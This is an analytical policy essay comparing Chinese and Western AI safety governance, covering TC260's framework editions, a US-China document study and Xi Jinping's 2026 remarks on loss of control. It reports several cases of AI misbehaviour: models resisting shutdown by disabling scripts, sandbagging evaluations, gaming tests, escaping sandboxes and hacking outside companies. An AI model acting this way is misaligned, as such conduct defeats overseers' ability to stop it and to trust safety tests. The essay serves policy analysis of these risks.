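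In a published risk assessment, a developer argues that a model's dangers are acceptable and sets out the tests and assumptions behind the argument. The one for Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, on subjects that include cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but its length doesn't make it easy to check. Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores meant, and thought Google had picked whichever older model made the new one look better by comparison. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic, in its August 2026 assessment, discussed two internal models, one of which it did not expect to deploy widely, and listed failures in its own procedures. A regulator would want this information, though it is of little use to a customer.

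Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. During security testing in May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three companies after Google's testing partner set up the test incorrectly. Google did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, according to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026). When they became public in September, Google was one of the few major laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The UK institute, by contrast, published a 35-page technical account of its July incidents within a week of discovering the problem.

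Even organisations willing to report incidents can report only those they have noticed. In the cases public by early August, the organisations took at least several days, and sometimes months, to detect the unwanted behaviour, according to Transformer. Bengio and colleagues consider the lack of incident reporting one reason nobody can say how well current safety practices work.

Outside access lets someone other than the developer run the tests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's released models. The UK institute also tests some models before release, but it cannot approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. A company can give inspectors extensive access and still tell the public almost nothing.

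The Chinese ethics texts of 2019 to 2022 left most of these choices open, although the 2021 demand that suppliers tell users what a product can and cannot do is a form of model documentation. Western practice is more specific, but much of it consists of what companies choose to publish, and only some is now required by law.

### Comparing 44 documents

Chinese policy texts and the practice of Western laboratories are not quite comparable. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a more systematic comparison. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They took the government texts from two existing collections of AI policy and added white papers and technical reports from companies. They excluded international declarations because they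 wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so the study is a useful check on the diplomatic texts.

The researchers went through each document line by line and assigned 430 quotations to categories of risk, such as bias, or of governance, such as external audits. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. They graded it "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides, "moderate" if the sides shared some understanding but differed in important ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

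| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of interpretability and explainability; lack of robustness; bias; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing and registration; watermarking |
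| Weak | Privacy | Information disclosure; risk assessments; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The transparency results are the most striking. The two countries' documents describe the lack of transparency as a problem in much the same way, but their overlap on information disclosure, the obvious remedy, is graded weak. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate categories in detail, so the reason for the weak grade is unclear. It is consistent with the idea that people can share a concern and still disagree about who should receive the information.

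Siddiqui and colleagues found the American documents more optimistic about turning explainability into rules and procedures. The Chinese documents more often treated opacity as an inherent problem of AI, and the company SenseTime wrote of an "interpretability risk". China's industry ministry, however, did connect explainability to new forms of governance. Siddiqui and colleagues defined the category broadly, as covering opaque mechanisms "and/or" the meaning of a system's output. This combines an inspector's question about how a system works with a loan applicant's question about what its output means. Two documents could therefore match in this category but call for different things.

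Uncertainty has no category of its own, and the nearest is reliability, which the US standards agency NIST defines as performing "as required, without failure". The strong overlap on reliability suggests that both countries want products that work, but that is quite different from sharing a worry about abilities that tests have missed.

The study's finding on dangerous capabilities is closer to that worry. In US documents, the test was how much an AI system would add to someone's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what the internet already offers. A Chinese state-linked think tank included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but filed them under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. That benchmark measures what a model will write rather than what it enables a person to do. However, a 2023 Chinese standard called for adversarial tests in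 which the attacker may have full control of the model's internals. This is ordinary security engineering, and it is evidence against the view that adversarial testing in China is only about censorship.

### How far the study can be trusted

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involved interpretation and that they did not formally measure agreement between coders. They were also looking for promising topics for dialogue, which may have inclined them to see common ground in borderline cases.

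A bigger problem is that the American and Chinese quotations come from different kinds of sources. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from the executive branch, and much of the material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 come from companies and 82 from state and party bodies. In some categories, then, the study is comparing the Biden administration with firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The documents also predate all three editions of TC260's safety framework, and the study leaves out the EU, Britain and the US states. The study is better evidence of what the two countries' documents had in common in early 2024 than of where their governments stand now.

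### Testing one pair of passages

Readers can test the strong grade for transparency against two of the passages behind it. Under NIST's voluntary 2023 risk framework, an AI system is transparent to the degree that its users can find out about it and its output. China's 2021 regulations on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, require providers to tell users about the rules behind the recommendations.

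In both passages, the information goes to the person using the system. NIST's definition covers any AI system, while the Chinese requirement covers one type of product. The rules behind a recommendation are clearly information about a system and its outputs, so the Chinese requirement falls within NIST's definition. The similar wording here reflects a similar meaning, and the Chinese version has the force of law.

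However, the agreement is about consumer transparency. Neither passage addresses whether a developer should publish its risk assessments, report a failed test or let outsiders examine an unreleased model. A developer could tell users exactly how its app chooses their videos without disclosing that one of its models had hacked into three companies.

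## How do China's AI safety frameworks classify opaque or uncontrollable systems?

TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework is much more specific than the earlier ethics texts. It lists risks, gives a cause for many of them and proposes countermeasures. TC260 has revised the list every September since, so the three editions show how the drafters' idea of a dangerous AI system has changed.

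### Who drafted the three editions, and do they bind anyone?

The CAC guided the work on all three, but different bodies organised it. For version 1.0, TC260 gathered views from across the AI industry and research community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among its acknowledged contributors. TC260 ran the third round with help from the China Academy of Cyberspace and the CAC's data and technology centre, Xinhua reported. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies.

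All three editions are voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 "not mandatory" in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), but adds that regulators may follow it when they oversee companies. Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company in the longer Chinese interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Chinese developers would be unwise to ignore such guidance, even though no one can fine them for breaking it.

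TC260's 2024 framework divided AI risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from how people use it. Version 2.0 added a third category for effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. The 2024 text has only the first two, although Geopolitechs describes all three as present from the start. The official English text of version 3.0 translates the Chinese word for the third category, 衍生, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Xi Jinping used nearly the same division in his July 2026 speech.

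### Opaque, fragile and unreliable models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists explainability as its first risk. It attributes this to the "complex internal workings" of deep learning, whose "black-box or grey-box inference process results in unpredictable and untraceable outputs". This makes it hard to correct problems quickly or establish who is accountable for them.

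Under the countermeasure, developers should keep improving explainability and predictability to give a "clear explanation for the internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results". The explanation should also accurately reflect the process that produced the result. If a bank told a rejected applicant that her debts were too high, it would also have to show that the model had relied on them. TC260 was thus asking for interpretability as well as explainability, but nobody can fully interpret large neural networks yet. The entry includes no test of whether an explanation is accurate and no advice on what to do with a system that nobody can explain.

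TC260 addresses transparency in a separate countermeasure, under which developers should "properly disclose the principles, capacities, application scenarios, and safety risks" of their products and label the products' outputs. TC260 does not specify in that passage who should receive the disclosure, so it could be users, regulators or the public.

Two years later, TC260 had dropped the box metaphor and wrote that the reasoning process is "not transparent" (不透明). Its description of the problem is otherwise almost unchanged, including the concern with tracing responsibility. Explainability, previously listed first, now follows four entries about the models themselves, which cover hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks, and behaviour that departs from expectations.

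The last of those four covers models that deceive their testers. Western safety researchers want to see inside models largely because of that possibility, but TC260's explainability entry is about repairing faults and assigning blame, and neither entry refers to the other. The explainability entry alone would give an engineer good reason to keep detailed logs, but no particular reason to build a probe for deception.

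A robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. TC260 blamed weak robustness on the size of neural networks and their non-linearity, which means that a small change in the input can produce a disproportionate change in the output. In 2024 it proposed only secure development standards that would remove as many flaws as possible and "enhance robustness". By 2025, according to Geopolitechs, the proposed measures included adversarial training, in which developers feed a model misleading inputs so that it learns to withstand them. This at least addresses the stated cause. The 2026 description of the risk is nearly the same as the original.

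TC260's view of hallucinations, in which a model presents invented content as fact, changed more. In 2024 it described the problem without explaining the cause, and recommended accurate and varied training data, protection against tampering, and technical means of spotting false outputs. Protection against tampering does little to prevent hallucinations, since they also occur in models that haven't been tampered with. Version 3.0 explains that a model uses limited data to approximate a complicated world, and that decisions based on statistics can't be absolutely reliable. This implies that better engineering will reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them, which is a franker statement of technical uncertainty than anything in the diplomatic texts.

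### Losing control of dangerous knowledge

Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" for two different dangers. Sheehan and Singer quote the first as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The second is an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) distinguishes both dangers in TC260's framework, describing the first as a malicious person gaining access to knowledge for building weapons of mass destruction and the second as an AI evading its creators and gathering resources and power for itself.

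The first danger is proliferation. The model may do exactly what its user asks, and a more obedient model is more useful to a terrorist. Counting every mention of "loss of control" in Chinese texts as evidence of concern about rogue AI would therefore include some unrelated passages.

TC260 had described this danger in 2024 without using the phrase. Under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", it warned of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make and use such weapons. This is close to the American test of how much AI adds to a user's abilities, and a clear advance on the Chinese benchmark that classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content.

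The 2024 countermeasures were to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove product features that people might abuse, and trace who uses a system. Version 2.0 explained the danger in more detail. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Version 2.0's account of how models trained on broad data may absorb the basics of weapons science, and how some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers a question.

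One countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 is excluding sensitive training data, in wording almost identical to that of 2024. It doesn't fit the new description very well. If a model can fetch a document on nerve agents when someone asks, removing that document from its training data won't stop the model from using it. A developer would also have to restrict what the model can look up.

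Open-weight models make all of this harder because a company can't trace the end use of a file that anyone can download. TC260 warned in 2025 that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer found this response unsatisfying, but they thought the warning was significant because it was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights.

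Version 3.0 states the trade-off between open and closed models more directly. TC260 writes that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because the developer alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque and outsiders can hardly audit them. This complaint is about corporate secrecy, and it could apply even to a perfectly interpretable model. Many Western advocates of outside testing make the same complaint. TC260 also has a national interest in making it, since the leading American models are closed and Chinese companies have increasingly promoted open ones.

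### Losing control of an AI system

In 2024 TC260 listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last of its 26 risks, under ethics. The entry describes the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". The ethics group also includes discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on employment and fertility.

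The countermeasures for that group have little to do with the scenario. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI systems with emergency management and control measures, which TC260 limits to key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. A more relevant proposal elsewhere in the same edition is to register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require protection throughout their life. Western proposals for frontier models often take this approach, but TC260 did not put a number on the threshold.

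Version 2.0 gave the scenario more weight. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 now wrote of a sudden "leap" in intelligence that might come before the struggle for control. Version 2.0 also added a governing principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations".

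Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to Jiang. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology thought the attention to extreme risks was among the most important updates. Both commentaries appeared with the regulator's approval, so neither is independent, but they show which interpretation officials were willing to promote.

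By version 3.0 the subject was no longer confined to the future. It appears in all three families:

- As an inherent risk, a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.
- As an application risk, an AI agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system.
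- As a secondary risk, AI may escape human control altogether.

A boxed passage on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" supports the first of these with examples. According to industry reports that TC260 does not name, some models kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others reportedly noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests, which also worries Bengio and colleagues.

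This is the strongest evidence in any of the three editions that the two sides mean the same thing by loss of control. The drafters describe the same behaviour as Western laboratories and draw the same conclusion about testing, though they seem to have learned of the behaviour largely from Western disclosures. The last case resembles a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, by agents that had escaped from OpenAI. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at the UK institute in August. TC260 does not identify any model as Chinese.

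The cases also cast doubt on one-click control, the main countermeasure of the year before, because a model that can disable its own shutdown script may keep running after the click. Cutting the power or revoking the system's access from outside would be harder for the model to defeat, unless it has already copied itself to other machines.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 sees signs that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through "recursive" self-improvement, in which models help to build better models. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This uncertainty is about the technology itself, whereas the State Council's "uncertainties" of 2017 were mostly about jobs, law and privacy.

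Chinese texts also use "loss of control" for ordinary accidents. In 2024, TC260 applied the term to AI systems in finance, energy or traffic that fail after misuse or an outside attack. In 2026, it applied the term to a single robot whose malfunction disrupts a whole warehouse or fleet. These accidents may be serious, but they do not require a machine that pursues its own aims.

Including a risk in the framework does not show how much priority it will get. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the possibility of losing control of AI with human-level general abilities, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame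 and rank them. TC260's principles fit that description. Promoting innovation remains the "first priority" (第一要务) in version 3.0, in the same paragraph that calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. TC260 had also called for such guidelines a year earlier.

### Agents and robots in version 3.0

The biggest structural change in 2026 was to give agents and robots their own groups of risks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Wen explains the change by noting that an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world.

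TC260 groups the risks of agents by where they arise in an agent's operation. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its goal while planning. The tools it calls may be faulty or hostile, and its stored memory may be wrong or poisoned. Most of these are familiar computer security problems, and an agent can have them without being misaligned. Even so, an agent that has too many permissions and misunderstands its instructions could do a great deal of damage.

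The remedies are in an appendix on managing agents, which is nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading of risks. OhmyNews summarises it as a kind of personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the access it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials and clears leftover processes when the agent is taken out of service. These measures limit what an agent can do and record what it did. They don't require an understanding of how the model reasons, and they are useful whether a mistake comes from a hidden aim or a misread instruction.

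Some of this may soon become compulsory. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, Outlook India reports. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world.

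For robots, TC260 is concerned about deceived sensors, physical injury, users' emotional dependence and failures that spread through a group of machines. It again cites hallucination, here as a cause of accidents. The kind of error that may embarrass a chatbot's user, such as an invented fact, could kill a patient if a surgical robot made it.

The opening principles changed too. The 2024 edition included a commitment to "safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests". The corresponding passage in version 3.0 omits it, and TC260 now lists dangers to human survival and development among those that need a prompt response. However, OhmyNews found that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The appendix thus treats a country's freedom from pressure to choose between rival powers as part of trustworthy AI.

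### Five levels of risk

TC260 introduced its grading system in 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. These levels were already in version 2.0, although OhmyNews presents them as new in 2026. The level depends on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

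The bank's loan model is used in finance, which is sensitive because a wrong decision can harm someone's livelihood. Its level of intelligence is low because it does one narrow job. If a small local bank uses it for a few thousand applicants a year, an assessor might call the risk "moderate". "Considerable" would be easier to defend if a national lender used it for tens of millions of people, because one systematic error would harm far more of them. If that lender then replaced the model with an agent that collects applicants' records, decides on loans and pays out the money without a human check, the use, the level of intelligence and the scale would all raise the risk, and the assessor might choose "major".

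Another assessor could reasonably disagree with each of these grades. TC260 expects sector regulators to adapt the system, and ten days after publishing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 system rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

Explainability is not one of the three factors. If a bank replaced an opaque network with a simple points table that any clerk could check, its grade might not change, even though applicants could challenge a refusal much more easily.

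The factors also suit products better than unreleased models. A frontier model still in testing has few users and no settled use, so two of the three factors are little help in judging its danger. Yet the Gemini model that broke into three companies in May 2026 was still in testing. TC260's 2024 proposal to register systems above a capability threshold would suit such a case better. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors, but its wording allows others.

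### How the categories match the EU's

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares with TC260's first classification. All four have counterparts in the Chinese texts.

| Systemic risk in the EU code | TC260 in 2024 | TC260 in 2025 and 2026 |
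|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Misuse of dual-use technology | Loss of control over weapons knowledge (2025) |
| Loss of control | AI becoming uncontrollable, as an ethical risk | Escape from human control; deception and disobedience added in 2026 |
| Cyber offence | Abuse for cyberattacks | A separate group in 2026, including attacks that agents begin themselves |
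| Harmful manipulation | Cognitive warfare and "information cocoons" | Both remain in 2026; emotional dependence added in 2025 |

TC260's risk categories closely match the EU's on weapons, although TC260 lists missiles where the EU lists radiological harm. They also match closely on cyberattacks, and much more closely on loss of control than they did in 2024. They match least on manipulation. TC260's entry on cognitive warfare covers fake news, extremist content and interference in other countries' affairs, so the victim is often a state. Its warning about users becoming emotionally dependent on human-like AI is closer to the idea of a model manipulating a person.

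The four leave out most of TC260's list, including opacity, hallucination, bias, unemployment, energy use, interrupted chip supplies and threats to "ideological security". This is partly because the EU's code concerns severe risks from a small number of models, while TC260 tries to cover the whole technology. The EU also deals with some of the remaining problems elsewhere. The Austrian customer with the poor credit rating, for instance, did not need the code to obtain an explanation. The inclusion of ideological security is more than a difference in scope, because it makes political control part of AI safety.

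The EU's code is more demanding about procedure. According to METR (2025), an American organisation that tests frontier models, a company that signs the code commits to adopting its own "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The next three commitments cover assessing systemic risks, and the two after that cover reducing them. A signatory therefore has to explain how it will handle loss of control in its own models, whereas a Chinese company can decide for itself how to respond to TC260's entry on the subject.

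Chinese officials want more checking than that. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace, which helped draft version 3.0, described to China Central Television a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same broadcast, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for whether a model's safety guardrails work.

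## What do Chinese leaders mean when they warn of losing control of AI?

TC260's drafters have described models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown, but the party leadership decides how seriously the Chinese state takes the danger, and it has said little in public. Its most important statement is Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One paragraph of the speech concerns risk, and a later sentence mentions loss of control (失控). Analysts disagree about what Xi meant and whether the message was mainly for foreigners.

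### What Xi said

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four points, on innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he asked countries to take seriously the "various types of inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control".

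These remedies are a general routine for handling accidents and would equally suit a flood or an epidemic. Monitoring detects trouble, a warning reaches the people who can act, and they follow a prepared plan. Xi did not specify who should monitor which systems, what should trigger a warning, or what responders should do about a model that will not stop. The promises to developing countries were more specific, including 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

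Xi ends the paragraph on risk by criticizing countries that overstretch "the national security concept" in AI and put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but Chinese officials regularly make this objection to American export controls.

Near the end of the speech, Xi called on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the original Chinese, which is slightly stronger, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these measures. The official English keeps the urgency but omits the idea that safeguards have to keep up with the technology. Western safety researchers often argue the same thing. Neither version specifies who might lose control of what.

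### Why the phrase is missing from the summary

Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's forum on the conference, thinks the reference to 失控 (loss of control) is the most interesting new element of the speech. It is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Yet the phrase does not appear in the official English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The summary includes the inherent and secondary risks, early warning and human control, but not the closing passage.

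Officials did not soften the message for foreigners. Xinhua published the full English text, including the phrase, on the day of the speech. The Chinese summary in People's Daily also leaves out the closing passage, though the newspaper printed the full speech on the same page. Whoever condensed the speech probably saw the passage, which opens with a classical quotation, as a rhetorical flourish. The omission is therefore weak evidence of secrecy, but it suggests that the officials who wrote the summaries did not see loss of control as the main news.

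### Was Xi repeating the regulator's categories?

Arcesati sees one cue, the word "inherent" (内生), that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also finds the pair "inherent and secondary" notable. But both words were already headings in TC260's safety framework, so Xi's speechwriters may simply have copied them.

Xi's wording closely matches TC260's three categories. He named two of them, and his call in the next sentence to prevent "abuses and malicious use" roughly covers the third, application risks. The Chair's Statement from the conference, which People's Daily also printed, uses similar terms in a point on AI agents. There, however, 内生 refers to safety that developers build into an agent, not to a type of risk. The word is common enough in Chinese policy writing that the speechwriters may have used it without drawing on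 TC260's list.

If they did copy it, "inherent" reveals less than Arcesati hopes. TC260 originally listed AI escaping human control under ethics, not among the inherent risks. It added deceptive and disobedient models to the inherent risks only in September 2026, two months after the speech. In July, a reader who knew the framework would have connected "inherent" with opacity, fragility and hallucination.

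By contrast, if Xi copied the phrase "preventing loss of control" (失控) from TC260, its meaning there included risks to human survival. According to The Straits Times, the principle that TC260 added in 2025 reads "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website had explained that the principle was meant for risks to human survival, including a scenario of "AI breaking loose". Both halves of the principle appear in Xi's speech, where he called AI a "trusted tool" in one passage and spoke of preventing loss of control in another.

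Some borrowing from TC260's framework seems likely on this evidence, though nobody outside the drafting process can confirm it. Companies and ministries would take a leader's use of TC260's terms as an endorsement of the framework.

### Disobedient machines or weakened people?

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Xi's sentence as a warning that AI "could escape human control". Xi's words imply that possibility without quite asserting it. MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate, so it had a reason to prefer the stronger wording.

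Arcesati is more cautious. She accepts that Xi may be increasingly worried about AI systems behaving unpredictably, but finds no clear sign that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xi's phrase could cover both worries, but they are different. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a company's records has behaved unpredictably. Alignment researchers also fear a system that understands the instruction but pursues something else and hides that it is doing so.

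A third possibility is that "human control" is partly about people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Two days before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Be a Tool of Humans"), an essay under the pen name Wen Ping (2026). Wen asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to algorithms. Wen's deeper fear is that AI will come to distribute information, resources and opportunities while the public "can neither understand nor question its operating logic".

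Control can be lost in this sense without any machine disobeying anyone. The bank's loan model could do exactly what the bank wants and still be an example, because the rejected applicant cannot challenge it. A stop button would not help, since the people able to press it would be satisfied with the results. Wen instead recommends laws, ethics reviews, public education and technology that is "traceable, explainable, and accountable". Explainability here is meant to help the public rather than an inspector looking for a deceptive model. Wen also mentions the uncertainty that technology brings to society, much as the State Council did in 2017.

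The essay may help explain the State Council's obscure 2017 phrase "robot alienation". Citing Marx, Wen argues that machines extend human abilities and should not be "alienated" (异化) into a force that dominates people. Wen uses the same Chinese word as the State Council, in its Marxist sense. This supports the view that the 2017 phrase was about people's relationship to machines, although Wen is a different writer and used the word nine years later.

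A week after the speech, *People's Daily* pursued a similar theme in an article from a series on the questions Xi had posed in Shanghai. In *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI Thinks for Us"), Wang Meihua (2026) worries about students who outsource their thinking. Official media were thus promoting a broad idea of human control. Western researchers share some of this concern, and the *International AI Safety Report* discusses risks to human autonomy.

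But neither article is a commentary on the sentence about 失控 ("loss of control"). Xi linked that sentence to the speed of technical progress and to regulation, which suggests he meant safeguards on AI systems more than better study habits. The narrow meaning fits "loss of control" best, while "always under human control" is broad enough to cover both meanings.

### Did the approach to the frontier change the message?

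Lu attributes the speech to the progress of Chinese AI. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China has to engage with shared international concerns if it wants to be a credible leader, and it also has to reassure customers abroad.

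Her account explains the emphasis better than the origin of the concern. In May 2023, when Chinese developers were still trying to catch up with ChatGPT, Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for better security governance of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023), participants wanted to assess potential risks and ensure "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". But they discussed AI together with "political security", so this was hardly a warning about autonomous machines.

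The party's Third Plenum in 2024 placed AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, as Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* reports. That grouping suggests that leaders see a danger to the public as well as to the party. Two months later, TC260 published its first scenario of AI seizing control. Both events came before DeepSeek's success in early 2025 persuaded many foreigners that China was close behind.

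Leaders had also heard from at least one scientist who takes the scenario seriously. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng may not have given the Politburo the same warning.

Lu's view of the change in emphasis has better support. In November 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on threats to human survival, but the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks. Eight months later, Xi discussed loss of control in public.

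But American models were also improving over the same months. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Either fear of foreign models or the progress of China's own could therefore explain the timing.

### A warning to the Politburo

Xi had already mentioned loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on "future industries". *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots with AI and 6G mobile networks. In the official account published the day after the session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi called only for measures against "related risks".

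*Qiushi* printed the full Chinese text of the speech months later. In it, Xi asks officials to prepare for "new types of risk", starting with 技术失控, or technology getting out of control, followed by ethical failures and the misuse of data. He proposes technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the same words as in July. The wording is therefore a stock formula that Xi has applied to fusion power as well as AI, and its use in Shanghai is not evidence of a special fear of AI.

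The January speech is better evidence that the concern is sincere. Xi was speaking to colleagues behind closed doors, and the first public account left out the warning. If he mentioned loss of control only to impress foreigners, he would have had no reason to raise it there. But the warning was one item in a list, and the speech was mostly about winning an industrial race.

### How high a priority?

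The expert who briefed the Politburo that day was Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write AI standards and tests products. Two months earlier, it had published the report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

AI Safety in China explains that CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries because they do limited harm but are likely and already possible. It gave lower priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level general abilities. CAICT rated the severity of this risk very high, but its near-term likelihood and technological maturity low.

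The last two factors overlap, since a danger is unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature, so the method comes close to marking down a distant danger twice. It also gives preparation a low priority until the technology exists, when there may be little time to prepare. CAICT partly addressed this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT's testing seems to have followed similar priorities. An early version of its safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Its published results from May 2025 covered only hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. But CAICT's 2025 report does list "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models.

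The CAC sounded more urgent in September 2026. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real external systems, Channel NewsAsia reports. CAICT had been assessing a future AGI, while Wang was describing what models had done that summer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged risks from AI in biology as well as loss of control. The biological risks come mainly from people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

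The CAC's view matters more than CAICT's because the CAC writes binding rules. The two views are also compatible, because an official could consider a machine takeover remote and still want to stop agents from breaking into computers this year.

### Sincere, strategic or both?

On 14 September, the day TC260 published its warnings about self-improving AI, *China Daily* called American executives' proposals to moderate AI development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". *Global Times*, another state newspaper, had argued the day before that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control".

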